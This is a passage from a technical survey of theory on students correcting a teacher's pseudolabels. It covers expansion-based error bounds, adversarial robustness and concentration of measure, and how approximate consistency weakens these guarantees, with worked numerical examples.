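Wei and colleagues also prove a result without a teacher. The learner looks for the most consistent classifier that assigns each label to a large enough share of the inputs, which rules out giving everything the same label. If every set of up to half of a class expands by some factor c above 1, and no class is too small, the learner recovers the true classes up to their names, with an error of at most μ times the larger of 2 and c/(c−1). Consistency can therefore sort inputs into the right groups by itself, and a teacher is needed only to name them. The theorem with a teacher needs a c above 3 because a student can spread the mistakes in the teacher's pseudolabels.

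Cai and colleagues use the teacher in nearly this way. They study a teacher trained on one population, the source, and a student that has to work on another, the target. Both populations consist of the same subpopulations in different forms. For example, the subpopulation of dogs might include poodles eating dog food in the source and Labradors eating meat in the target. The teacher may be wrong on every target input. It only has to give the correct label more often than any other label, by some margin m, in each source subpopulation.

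Their student minimises its disagreement with the teacher on the source, subject to R(G), measured over both populations, being at most μ. Expansion must hold within each subpopulation, including between its source and target forms, whereas Wei and colleagues' theorem requires it across each whole class, which may consist of several disconnected groups.

The proof has two steps. First, consider a subpopulation in which the student gives most inputs one label and a few inputs another. By expansion, the minority has many neighbours outside itself, and wherever two neighbours have different labels the student is inconsistent at one of them. Since the student may be inconsistent on at most a share μ of inputs, the minorities must be small, and the student gives nearly one label to each subpopulation. In the second step, agreement with the teacher on the source decides which label that is. Choosing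 the wrong one costs more disagreements than choosing the right one, because the teacher is right more often than it is wrong in any one way. The student can therefore afford the wrong label only in subpopulations that are small in total. The resulting bound on the target error is

8kμ/m × the larger of 3 and (c+1)/(c−1),

where k is the most by which any subpopulation's share can grow from source to target.

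The teacher's error enters Cai and colleagues' bound only through the margin m, so the student's error falls to zero as μ does. When source and target are the same population, the factor 8k becomes 4. In that case, for a teacher with a 10% error in every subpopulation and two possible labels, m is 0.8, and for c = 5 the bound is 15μ. Wei and colleagues' bound for the same teacher is 5% + 2.5μ. Cai and colleagues' bound is lower than this only when μ is below 0.4%. It guarantees an improvement on the teacher only when μ is below about 0.67%, which requires the student to be consistent on more than 99.3% of inputs.

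Wei and colleagues set no limit on the student's inconsistency R(G), and their bound rises with it. Cai and colleagues limit it to μ. Their weights contain no c, but the engineer has to know μ. Setting μ below the true labelling's own inconsistency would exclude the true labelling, and setting it far above would make the guarantee useless.

Cai and colleagues trained students to recognise 30 broad categories of images and tested them on subtypes that were absent from the labelled data. A model trained only on the labelled subtypes got 56.7% of the new ones right. FixMatch, an existing method that trains a model to give strongly altered images the same label as mildly altered ones, reached 72.6%. The better of two methods designed to make the two populations look alike reached 64.0%. The result supports the general idea that consistency spreads labels, but it doesn't test the bound, because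 FixMatch doesn't enforce a limit on R(G).

### When some mistakes cost more

All of these bounds count every mistake equally, so a student that ignores a rare class can still have a low error. *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics* (Rangwani, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) extends Wei and colleagues' theorem to errors with a different weight for each class. The work is also a chapter of Rangwani's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2024).

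The weights also apply to consistency. If mistakes on a rare class count ten times as much as others, so does inconsistency on inputs of that class, and the student has to be more consistent there than elsewhere. The expansion condition likewise applies to the class-reweighted population, and the factor c must again exceed 3.

Wei and colleagues assume that every input belongs to exactly one class. Rangwani and colleagues drop this assumption because the weights matter most for inputs that could belong to either of two classes. Since there is then no true labelling to compare the student with, they use the classifier with the lowest weighted error among those that are sufficiently consistent. The bound becomes

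weighted error ≤ 2/(c−1) × teacher's weighted error + (c+1)/(c−1) × reference classifier's weighted error + 4c/(c−1) × reference classifier's weighted inconsistency.

The theorem is useful only if some classifier is both accurate and consistent on the classes that matter most. Rangwani and colleagues assume that such a classifier exists and argue that large networks can represent it.

They tested the approach on IMDb film reviews, after making one class 100 times as common as the other. A standard method that combines pseudolabels with a consistency penalty had an average accuracy of 50% over the two classes and got every review in the rare class wrong. It evidently gave every review the common label, which makes a student perfectly consistent. With the weights, the student labeled at least 75% of the reviews in each class correctly.

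## Consistency and adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label. Lang and colleagues note that when the allowed alterations of x are its neighbours in N(x), a student is consistent at x exactly when x has no adversarial example. The inconsistent mass ρ is then the share of inputs that have one.

Research on adversarial examples, most of it about images, is therefore directly relevant to how hard it is to get a consistent student. But that research usually measures something slightly different from consistency.

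### An unchanged label and a correct label

Consistency requires only that the classifier's label stay the same, not that it be correct. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier robust at x if it is consistent there, and astute at x if its label is also the true one. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs at which it is astute, and its robust error is the remaining share.

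Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = true error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that have a neighbour with a different label. The inconsistent mass includes all of these inputs. It also includes any input that the classifier gets wrong if some neighbour has a different label. Therefore

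robust error − true error ≤ ρ ≤ robust error.

Suppose a student labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an adversary can change its label on 30 of those 80 and on 5 of the other 20. The true error is 20%, the boundary error 30% and the robust error 50%, while ρ is 35%. The adversary can't change the student's label on the other 15 mislabelled images, so they count towards the robust error but not towards ρ.

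An example by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the measures can differ. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into narrow strips that alternate between two classes, and let an adversary move a point by the width of a strip. The classifier that labels every point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because every point is within reach of the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" is perfectly consistent and has no boundary error, so its robust error equals its true error of 50%. The correction theorems give no useful guarantee here, because the true label changes within every neighbourhood and the separation error μ is therefore 100%.

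Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. Its objective has one term that rewards agreement with the true label and another that penalises the difference between the network's output on x and its output on the worst altered version of x. Only the first term uses the true label, and replacing that label with a pseudolabel gives an objective of the same form as that of Wei and colleagues.

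### The inequality between error and inconsistency

Suppose a class expands by a factor c, and E is the set of its inputs that the student gets wrong. By expansion, E and its neighbours hold at least c × P(E) of the class, so at least (c − 1) × P(E) lies in the neighbourhood of E but outside E. The student is right on those inputs, and each of them has a neighbour that the student labels wrongly. It is inconsistent at all of them, and so

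ρ ≥ (c − 1) × P(E).

This holds for any student if the expansion condition covers sets as large as E and c × P(E) is no more than the probability of the whole class.

The inequality limits the error of a consistent student to ρ/(c − 1). With c = 5, a student that is inconsistent on 2% of a class is wrong on at most 0.5% of it. The derivation does not involve a teacher or pseudolabels.

A teacher is needed to meet the condition on the size of E. A student that labels every dog "cat" is consistent at every dog, and the inequality doesn't restrict it because there are no correctly labelled dogs next to its mistakes. When Wei and colleagues have no teacher, they rely on a rule that the student must use every label often enough, but that rule would still permit a student that swaps the labels for dogs and cats.

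Pseudolabels exclude both students, because a student's error in a class is at most the teacher's error plus the weak error, which is the share of the class on which the student disagrees with the teacher. If the teacher mislabels 10% of the dogs and the student disagrees with it on 10%, the student is wrong on at most 20%. The student that calls every dog a cat disagrees with the teacher on every dog the teacher labels correctly, so its weak error is at least 90%. As long as sets of up to 20% of the class expand by a factor of 5, the limit of 0.5% then applies to the first student.

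If the penalty R(G) replaces ρ, the limit is weaker, because the inconsistent inputs may include the student's own mistakes. The count then gives

P(E) ≤ c/(c − 1) × R(G).

This is 2.5% when R(G) is 2%. For the same figures, the lemma behind Wei and colleagues' correction theorem gives 10%. They attribute the difference between their results with and without pseudolabels to what each result assumes. The lemma requires expansion only from small sets and holds for every student, however inconsistent.

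### From a few errors to the whole class

The same inequality gives a lower bound on the number of adversarial examples. If a student makes any errors in an expanding class, its boundary error is at least c − 1 times its true error. The bound can also be extended to inputs more than one step from an error, because the set of inputs within one step also expands.

Suppose c is 1.5 for all sets of up to half a class and the student is wrong on 1% of the class. Then at least 1.5% of the class is within one step of an error, 2.25% within two steps and 57% within ten. Once more than half the class is within reach, the same argument applies to the inputs still out of reach. None of them can have a neighbour among the inputs reached by the previous step, so their share shrinks by a factor of at least 1.5 with every step. After twenty steps, more than 99% of the class is within reach of an error.

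For a Gaussian class the growth is much faster. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the class and one step is one standard deviation, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality at least 75% of the class lies within three steps of an error and at least 99.6% within five. Five steps is a short distance, since two typical inputs in 10,000 dimensions are about 141 standard deviations apart. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the same inequality to connect a classifier's errors on noisy images with adversarial examples. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the versions of an image with Gaussian noise added, at least half of those versions lie within about 2.3 standard deviations of a mislabelled point.

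Mathematicians call this property of high-dimensional spaces concentration of measure, and several groups used it in 2018 to explain adversarial examples. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied the task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more. A search designed to find errors still found some, and the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

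Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for any classifier on these spheres, the error rate on the inner sphere limits the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error. At an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling that limit requires an error rate below two in a million. The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and they trained one, a simpler network whose form suited the problem and which learned a boundary that separates the spheres perfectly.

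*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated space, where nearly all points are close to any set that holds half the probability. Suppose that at least half of the inputs were further than a distance b from every error. By concentration, nearly all inputs would lie within b of that half. If the few exceptions have a smaller share than the errors, some error must also lie within b of that half, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the inputs are within b of an error. Applying concentration again to those inputs shows that almost all inputs are within a slightly larger distance of an error.

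The result covers, for example, inputs made of many independent parts, some of which an adversary may replace. With 10,000 parts and an error rate of 1%, replacing about 230 parts is enough to cause errors on half of all inputs, and replacing about 300 is enough for nearly 99%.

Given these results, a student that is consistent nearly everywhere in a class that expands strongly in every direction must also be right nearly everywhere, so the correction theorems assume almost as much as they conclude. The consistency condition is still useful because an engineer can check it without true labels. The theorem of Lang and colleagues avoids part of the problem because it requires expansion only from the good points into the bad ones. A group of wrongly labelled inputs can then have no correctly labelled neighbours, which is how the student in the example with 1,000 inputs could be consistent and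 still make 69 mistakes.

### Why the classes must stay apart

The theorems need each class to expand within itself while the classes stay apart. If concentration held for the whole population, the theorems would give no useful guarantee. For example, if dogs and cats were two halves of a single bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions, almost every dog would be close to some cat. Even the true labelling would then be inconsistent at almost every input, and μ would be near 100%.

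*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) examines when real data might avoid adversarial examples. Its theorems apply to classes on a high-dimensional sphere or cube, and their guarantees weaken as a class's inputs become more densely packed. If a class is spread evenly over half of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and a classifier assigns its label to at most half of the sphere, then all but about 0.006% of the class is either misclassified or within a distance of 0.2 of an adversarial example. If the densest part of the class were 100,000 times as dense as an even spread, the theorem would guarantee nothing at that distance.

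Shafahi and colleagues tested this idea on images. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions without making the images more varied. They proved that this leaves the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged if the size of the alterations grows to match. They then compared enlarged digits, which have 3,136 pixel values, with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. Classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without training against adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the variety of the images matters more than the number of dimensions, and called the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the adversary and the measure of distance.

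Concentration arguments can also apply to a network's weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth and any width, so a network can have them before training.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

A student that corrects its teacher has to be both accurate and consistent, and researchers have disagreed about whether these goals conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image could fool the more accurate ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which the conflict is unavoidable.

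In their problem the label is +1 or −1. One feature of the input equals the label 95% of the time. The input also has a large number d of weak features, each mostly noise with a mean shifted slightly towards the label. When d is 10,000, a shift of 0.03 is enough for the average of the weak features to predict the label more than 99% of the time. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the shift in all the weak features.

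After that change, an input of class +1 with a correct strong feature looks just like an unaltered input of class −1 with a misleading strong feature. Unaltered inputs of the second kind are 19 times rarer than those of the first. A classifier that is more than 95% accurate must get some of the rare inputs right, so it gets the altered common inputs that look like them wrong. Each percentage point of accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%, and one with 99% accuracy at most 19%.

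A fully consistent student has the same accuracy with and without an adversary, so in this problem it cannot exceed 95%. Consistency can still help if the teacher is 90% accurate, because a student that uses only the strong feature is more accurate than that teacher. But if the teacher is 97% accurate, a fully consistent student must be less accurate than its teacher, however it is trained.

Yang and colleagues replied that real images are not like this. They call a data set r-separated if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For every r-separated data set, the classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to alterations of size r. This is because a dog image altered by at most r is still within r of the dog images and at least r away from the images of every other class.

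They then measured the separation in four image data sets, defining distance as the largest change to any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Usual size of alteration in experiments | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
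| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the size of the usual alteration, so an accurate and robust classifier of these images exists.

Distances between sampled images are weaker evidence about the whole population. Training images are far from one another even within a class, so a sample would show a gap between classes even if some possible dog and cat images were much closer together. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove perfect accuracy and robustness are possible for the whole distribution. They expect very close pairs from different classes to be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

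Both theorems are correct, but they assume different data. The adversary of Tsipras and colleagues can erase the evidence for the true class at almost every input, so μ is close to 100%. In r-separated data, alterations of size r never reach another class, so μ is zero. Whether a student can be both accurate and consistent therefore depends on whether the neighbourhood crosses between classes. If it does, the student has to give up accuracy to be consistent.

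If Yang and colleagues are right about images, something else must explain why robust training lowers accuracy in practice. They found that the most robust networks had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and that these gaps narrowed with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. A robust classifier may need more examples. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows this for classes that a straight boundary can separate. Many boundaries separate such classes accurately, but if the allowed alterations are as large as the gap between the classes permits, only one boundary is fully robust, and the number of examples needed to find it depends on the dimension of the data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning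 robust classifiers that work on new inputs, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

### Unlabelled data as a source of robustness

A shortage of examples is easier to fix when the examples don't need true labels. In pseudolabel correction, consistency helps a student learn the right labels from unlabelled data. In 2019, two groups did the reverse and used pseudolabelled data to make a student robust.

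*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) builds on the fact that a classifier's smoothness around natural images can be estimated without labels. If robust training can tolerate some wrong labels, a teacher can label the extra images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) called their version robust self-training. They trained a teacher on the labelled images, used it to label new ones, and trained a robust student on all of them. In a simple model with Gaussian classes, they proved that this method reaches high robust accuracy with no more true labels than high ordinary accuracy requires.

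They then added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, which raised robust accuracy more than five points above the best earlier results. On SVHN, extra images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and using the true labels would have added less than one point more. The teacher's mistakes evidently did little harm to the student's robustness. But these experiments test whether unlabelled data makes consistency easier to learn, and don't show that consistency caused the student to correct its teacher.

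### Standard alterations and the theorems' neighbourhoods

Published robust accuracies give a rough idea of how far a network can be from the consistency that the strict theorems require. In 2019, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 in each pixel value. The earlier defences that Zhang and colleagues compared it with reached at most about 47%. These figures come from specialised robust training, and the methods have improved since then.

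A robust accuracy of 57% means a robust error of 43%. If 15 points of that error were mistakes on unperturbed images, the network would be inconsistent on at least 28% of images. With c = 5, each point of inconsistency adds 2.5 points to the bound of Wei and colleagues, so the penalty term alone would contribute 70 points, making the bound too loose to be useful for such a student.

The neighbourhoods in the theorems are often larger than these alterations, because B(x) also includes the augmented versions of x. Cropping or flipping a photograph changes many of its pixel values by far more than 0.031. A student that is consistent only under small pixel changes need not give two crops of a photograph the same label. If the neighbourhoods don't connect such crops, a class may expand too little.

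Pixel distance is also a poor guide to which inputs belong to the same class. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher* (Ma and Ying, 2020) illustrates this with a picture that looks like a face and a similar one that looks like two fishes, which are a Euclidean distance of 43 apart. Adding noise to the face moves it 89 from the original, but it still looks like the same face. The paper therefore defines robustness relative to whoever supplies the true labels, and shows that a student can be robust to small Euclidean changes without being robust in this sense, and vice versa.

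Besides paraphrases, Lang and colleagues suggest a neighbourhood of all inputs whose embeddings lie within some radius of the embedding of x. A linear student on those embeddings is exactly consistent at x if the embedding of x is further than that radius from the student's decision boundary. The student may also be consistent at inputs closer to the boundary, since the neighbourhood contains only the embeddings of real inputs, not every point within the radius.

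## What the guarantee loses when consistency is only approximate

Trained networks rarely give an input the same label as all of its neighbours, so a usable theorem has to allow some inconsistency. Lang and colleagues allow the student to be inconsistent at some inputs, and their bound on its error rises with the mass ρ of those inputs. They also count an input as consistent if the student gives a different label to no more than a share η of its neighbours. Raising this tolerance lowers ρ but makes the expansion condition harder to meet.

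### The cost of inconsistent inputs

Lang and colleagues prove three theorems that contain ρ, each with its own coefficient. The last column gives the coefficients for the negative film reviews, where α is 0.11 and c is 0.85.

| Theorem | Coefficient on ρ | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Their correction theorem | 2c′α / (1 − 2c′α) | 0.23 |
| Their restatement of Wei and colleagues' theorem | 2 | 2 |
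| Inputs that the teacher left unlabelled, with equal expansion into good and bad points | 1 + α / (1 − 2α) | 1.14 |

Inconsistency weakens the correction theorem only by lowering the share of bad points that the student is guaranteed to get right. Each unit of ρ lowers this share by c′, which, by the accounting relation, raises the bound by 2c′α. The additional mistakes lower the guaranteed share again, and dividing by 1 − 2c′α accounts for this. Mistakes at inconsistent good points add no separate term, because they are disagreements with the teacher and the weak error already includes them.

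The proof needs consistency only at the good points, but the bound uses the mass of all inconsistent points in the class. The bound is therefore too pessimistic for a student that is inconsistent mainly at the bad points.

Setting the bound equal to α and solving for ρ gives the condition for guaranteed correction:

ρ < 1 − α − weak error / (2c′α).

For the negative reviews, this works out to the 26% calculated earlier.

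The restated theorem of Wei and colleagues has the form

true error ≤ weak error − α + 2qα + 2ρ,

where q is the share of the bad points that a set must exceed before it has to expand. The coefficient is 2 because an inconsistent input can do damage twice. Suppose the teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 inputs and the student disagrees with it on 100. If the student is inconsistent at 50 bad points and leaves them unrepaired, it needs only 50 disagreements to repair the rest. It can spend the other 50 on spoiling good points. That makes 100 mistakes from 50 inconsistent inputs.

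Lang and colleagues point out that the coefficient in their own simplified bound, 2α/(1 − 2α), is below 2 whenever α is below 1/3. Their full bound is slightly better, because its coefficient is below 2 whenever c′α is below 1/3.

Inconsistency raises the restated theorem's bound by more than the coefficient of ρ alone, because it also requires a larger q. The theorem applies only if the student disagrees with the teacher, is inconsistent, or both, on at most a share α(1 + q(k − 1)) of inputs, where k is the number of good neighbours per unrepaired mistake (about 1.4 for the negative reviews). In the worst case, where the student is never inconsistent and in disagreement at the same input, each percentage point of ρ adds about 7 points to the bound. The bound starts at about 6% and passes the teacher's 11% before ρ reaches 1%.

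For unlabelled inputs, the coefficient is always above 1. The teacher gives no label there, so a mistake at an inconsistent input doesn't show up in the weak error and the proof has to count every such input as a possible mistake. For the consistent inputs, Lang and colleagues use expansion from the unlabelled inputs into both the good and the bad points. Where the student is wrong on an unlabelled input, it is also wrong on good neighbours and disagrees with the teacher there. Where it is right, it disagrees with the teacher on bad neighbours. The weak error therefore limits how many unlabelled inputs it can get wrong. (As printed, the formal theorem multiplies the coefficient by the consistent share of inputs. The proof has the inconsistent share, which is evidently what they meant.)

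The 1.14 in the table assumes equal expansion into good and bad points, but the measured factors for the unlabelled negative reviews were 0.16 and 0.98. With factors this unequal, the published formula for the coefficient gives a negative number, but the line of the proof before the final simplification still works and gives about 4. The precondition then holds only if the student is inconsistent on at most roughly 2% of these reviews. Even with full consistency, the bound was 0.37, while the student's actual error was 0.16 in its worst run.

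*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* applies the same argument to inputs that contain only the harder pattern. Its coefficient is 2cε, where ε is the teacher's error on those inputs, and only inconsistency at the correctly labelled overlap points counts. When ε is 40% and c is 0.85, the coefficient is 0.68. The coefficient has no denominator because the student's mistakes on the hard inputs don't reduce the number of overlap points from which the correct label can spread.

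### From average inconsistency to inconsistent mass

An engineer can estimate the average inconsistency γ by sampling random inputs and one random neighbour of each, then counting how often the student labels the two differently. The theorems are stated in terms of ρ instead, so Lang and colleagues use Markov's inequality to convert γ to ρ.

For each input, take the share of its neighbours that the student labels differently from the input itself. The average of these shares is γ. An input counts as inconsistent if its share is above η. If inconsistent inputs made up more than γ/η of the total, they alone would push the average above γ. Therefore

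ρ ≤ γ/η.

For example, if γ is 2% and η is 10%, the student is inconsistent at no more than 20% of inputs.

The 26% limit on ρ for the negative reviews then limits γ. The student may give different labels to at most about 2.6% of random pairs of neighbours at η = 0.1, and at most about 1.3% at η = 0.05. Each percentage point of γ adds 2.3 points to the bound at η = 0.1 and 4.7 points at η = 0.05. A tolerance of zero would allow no inconsistency, since even a small average could come from every input having one neighbour with a different label.

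Markov's inequality covers the worst case, in which each inconsistent input only just exceeds the tolerance η. Real inconsistency may be concentrated on fewer inputs. Suppose 10% of the negative reviews are borderline cases that the student labels differently from half of their paraphrases, and the student is fully consistent on the other 90%. Then γ is 5%. At η = 0.1, Markov's inequality gives only ρ ≤ 50%, and the resulting bound is 17%. The true ρ is 10%, which gives a bound of 7%, well below the teacher's 11%.

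Measuring ρ directly avoids this loss but takes more work. Estimating γ takes only one neighbour per input, but judging whether a student differs on more than 5% of an input's neighbours takes dozens, and many more if the share is close to 5%.

Either measurement also depends on how the engineer samples the neighbours. The theorem defines γ using neighbours sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the population, so a paraphrase that nobody would write has almost no effect on it. A paraphrasing model may produce such texts often, or favour one style of rewriting, and then the measured γ isn't the one in the theorem. The theorem's γ also uses only pairs whose first input the teacher labelled.

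### Expansion that survives the loss of some links

Once a student may predict different labels for some neighbouring points, plain expansion no longer guarantees repairs. Most of the bad points may neighbour a set of good points, but only through a few rare neighbours. If the tolerance covers these neighbours, the student can differ on exactly those and repair nothing. Lang and colleagues therefore require robust expansion, an idea from research on random walks and graph partitioning.

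The robust neighbourhood is based on a graph with one node for every possible input and a link between every two neighbours. The weight of a link is the product of the two inputs' probabilities, so a link between two common inputs weighs more than one between two rare inputs. For a set U of good points, many sets of inputs V will receive at least a share 1 − η of the total weight of U's links. The size of U's robust neighbourhood among the bad points is the smallest share of the bad points that any such V contains.

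The data have robust expansion with factor c if this smallest share is more than c times U's share of the good points, for every U that some student could produce and that holds more than a share q of them. At η = 0, V has to contain all of U's neighbours, so the definition reduces to plain expansion.

One lemma connects this definition to the student. Lang and colleagues call a link good if the student gives both ends the same label and bad otherwise, regardless of the teacher's labels. This report calls these links agreeing and conflicting, to avoid confusion with good and bad points. If the student is consistent within the tolerance at an input, conflicting links carry at most a share η of that input's link weight. If this is true at every input in U, they also carry at most a share η of the total weight of U's links, so the inputs that U reaches through agreeing links receive at least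 1 − η of that total.

These inputs therefore form one of the possible sets V, so their share of bad points is at least the smallest share in any such set. Let U be the good points where the student is correct and consistent within the tolerance. The student gives the bad points joined to U by agreeing links the same label as their neighbours in U, so it labels them correctly. This yields the inequality s ≥ cv from the exact proof, and every later step stays the same. The formula for the bound is also unchanged, but ρ and c have new meanings.

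The new c is at most the old one because raising η lets V leave out more of the links, and leaving out those that lead to bad points does the most damage. The limits of 2.6% and 1.3% on γ use the measured c of 0.85, which comes from plain expansion. That estimate counts a rewritten review fully, however rarely anyone would write it. Lang and colleagues did not measure robust expansion, so the limits are optimistic by an unknown amount.

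### How large the tolerance can be

The tolerance η must be smaller than the share of a good point's neighbours that are bad points, because otherwise the robust neighbourhood can be empty. The set V in its definition may contain any inputs, but only bad points count toward its size. So V can be every input except the bad points. If the bad points receive at most a share η of the weight of U's links, this V qualifies and has size zero, which makes the robust neighbourhood of U empty and c zero.

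The copying student shows why the definition has to work this way. Suppose that all 1,000 inputs in a class are neighbours of one another and the teacher mislabels 100 of them. Plain expansion is as strong as it can be, with c = 1 and q = 0, because every good point has every bad point as a neighbour. A student that copies the teacher differs from a good point on 10% of its neighbours and from a bad point on 90% of them. Its average inconsistency is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. At η = 0.1, however, it counts as consistent at all 900 good points, so ρ is only 10%. (Markov's inequality allows up to 180%, which is no limit at all.)

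This student has a weak error of zero and a true error of 10%. If the theorem accepted plain expansion, its formula would give a true error of −10%. Robust expansion prevents this because c is zero when η reaches 10%, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for any student. A perfect student is also right and consistent at all 900 good points, so it produces the same set U, which has no robust neighbourhood among the bad points.

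*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) reuses the theorem but misses this point. It trains a model to score the individual steps of a chain of biological reasoning, using majority votes among several automatic labellers as pseudolabels because expert judgments of every step would cost too much. Its theorem has the same formula, including the 2c′α term on ρ, and the same tolerance η, but its expansion condition counts all the neighbours of a set even when η is above zero.

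The copying student is a counterexample to Chan and colleagues' theorem. Suppose half of the steps are correct and half incorrect, all steps of the same kind are neighbours, and the labels are wrong on 10% of each kind. Chan and colleagues give each label a reliability, here 1 for the right labels and 0 for the wrong ones. They measure expansion by comparing probabilities instead of shares, so c is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. At η = 0.1, the copying student meets every condition of the theorem, including the assumption that neighbours have the same true label. The formula gives a maximum error of 8%, but the student's error is 10%. The theorem is therefore false as stated for tolerances above zero. Their experimental results don't depend on it, and using the robust neighbourhood in the definition would remove the counterexample.

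In the fully connected class, c can be calculated for any tolerance. V has to contain all but a share η of the class. It contains the fewest bad points when it leaves out only bad points, and it then still contains a share 1 − η/α of them. The set of all good points determines the factor, so c is 1 − η/α. If the student's weak error is 10%, the same as the teacher error, the largest inconsistency at which the theorem still guarantees correction is as follows.

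| Tolerance η | Robust expansion c | Largest ρ | Largest γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 35% | 0.35% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 29% | 0.58% |
| 3% | 0.7 | 21% | 0.62% |
| 4% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.40% |
| 5% | 0.5 | none | none |

A higher tolerance helps at first, because Markov's inequality then gives a smaller ρ for the same γ. Above a tolerance of about 2.7%, the loss of expansion outweighs this gain. At best, the theorem guarantees correction when the student gives different labels to fewer than 0.63% of random pairs of neighbours. The copier does so for 18% of pairs, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any student between these rates.

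The limit is much stricter than the example requires. When all inputs in a class are neighbours and there are two labels, a student that is wrong on a share p of the class gives different labels to a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs. When this share is γ = 0.63%, p is either 0.3% or 99.7%, and a weak error of 10% rules out the second. The student is therefore wrong on 0.3% of the class, but the theorem guarantees only an error below 10%.

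The tolerance also changes the comparison with the theorem of Wei and colleagues. The restated version of that theorem needs expansion from the student's unrepaired mistakes into the good points. In the fully connected class, 90% of a bad point's links lead to good points, so this expansion holds at a much larger tolerance, with nine good neighbours per bad point at η = 0 and still three at η = 0.6. With the same weak error of 10%, the restated theorem guarantees correction up to a γ of about 2.0%, at a tolerance of about 60%, even if the student's inconsistencies and disagreements never coincide. This limit is about three times that of the theorem with the smaller coefficient. The comparison at α = 1/3 holds for a given ρ, but an engineer who knows only γ can choose a larger η for the restated theorem.

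Real neighbourhoods are not fully connected, so the share of links from good points to bad ones could be higher or lower than α. It cannot be much higher if all neighbourhoods are about equally probable. The bad points then have only a share α of all link ends, so even if all their links led to good points, these would make up only α/(1 − α) of the good points' links. For the negative reviews, that is about 12%. A tolerance above this makes the robust expansion of the full set of good points zero, unless the bad points have unusually many neighbours.

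### When most inputs have no pseudolabel

The ceiling on η is much lower when the teacher labels few inputs. In the film-review experiment, the teacher labelled only 6% of the reviews, and a paraphrase of a labelled review may contain neither of the teacher's two words. Links to such paraphrases add to the total weight of U's links but lead to no bad points.

Suppose again that all inputs in a class are neighbours of one another, but the teacher labels only 6% of them and gets a tenth of those wrong. Bad points are then 0.6% of the class and receive 0.6% of each good point's link weight. The robust neighbourhood is empty at any tolerance of 0.6% or more, including the 5% and 10% used above. All the limits on η and γ in the last table shrink to 6% of their previous values. The largest γ that guarantees correction falls from 0.63% to 0.038%, which means the student can give different labels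 to only about one in 2,600 random pairs of neighbours. For the restated theorem of Wei and colleagues, the limit falls from 2.0% to 0.12%.

A copier is also harder to detect in this setting. Suppose it repeats the teacher's labels on the 6% and gets every unlabelled input right. It labels a good point differently from only 0.6% of that point's neighbours. Drawing the first input of each pair from the whole class gives an average inconsistency of 1.2%, which makes the copier look highly consistent. Drawing it only from the labelled inputs, as the theorem does, raises the figure to 10.5%, because a tenth of these inputs are bad points, which the copier labels differently from almost all of their neighbours.

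The bag-of-words student in the film-review experiment behaved this way on negative reviews. It was wrong on less than 1% of them and still corrected none of the teacher's mistakes.

Real paraphrases could give a better or worse ratio than even mixing, because paraphrases of a review that contains "horrible" may use "incredible" more or less often than other negative reviews do. Lang and colleagues did not need to settle this, since plain expansion requires only one suitable paraphrase, and they prompted GPT-4 to write one for each bad review. A robust estimate would have to measure how often such paraphrases occur without prompting.

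### Adversarial examples at every input

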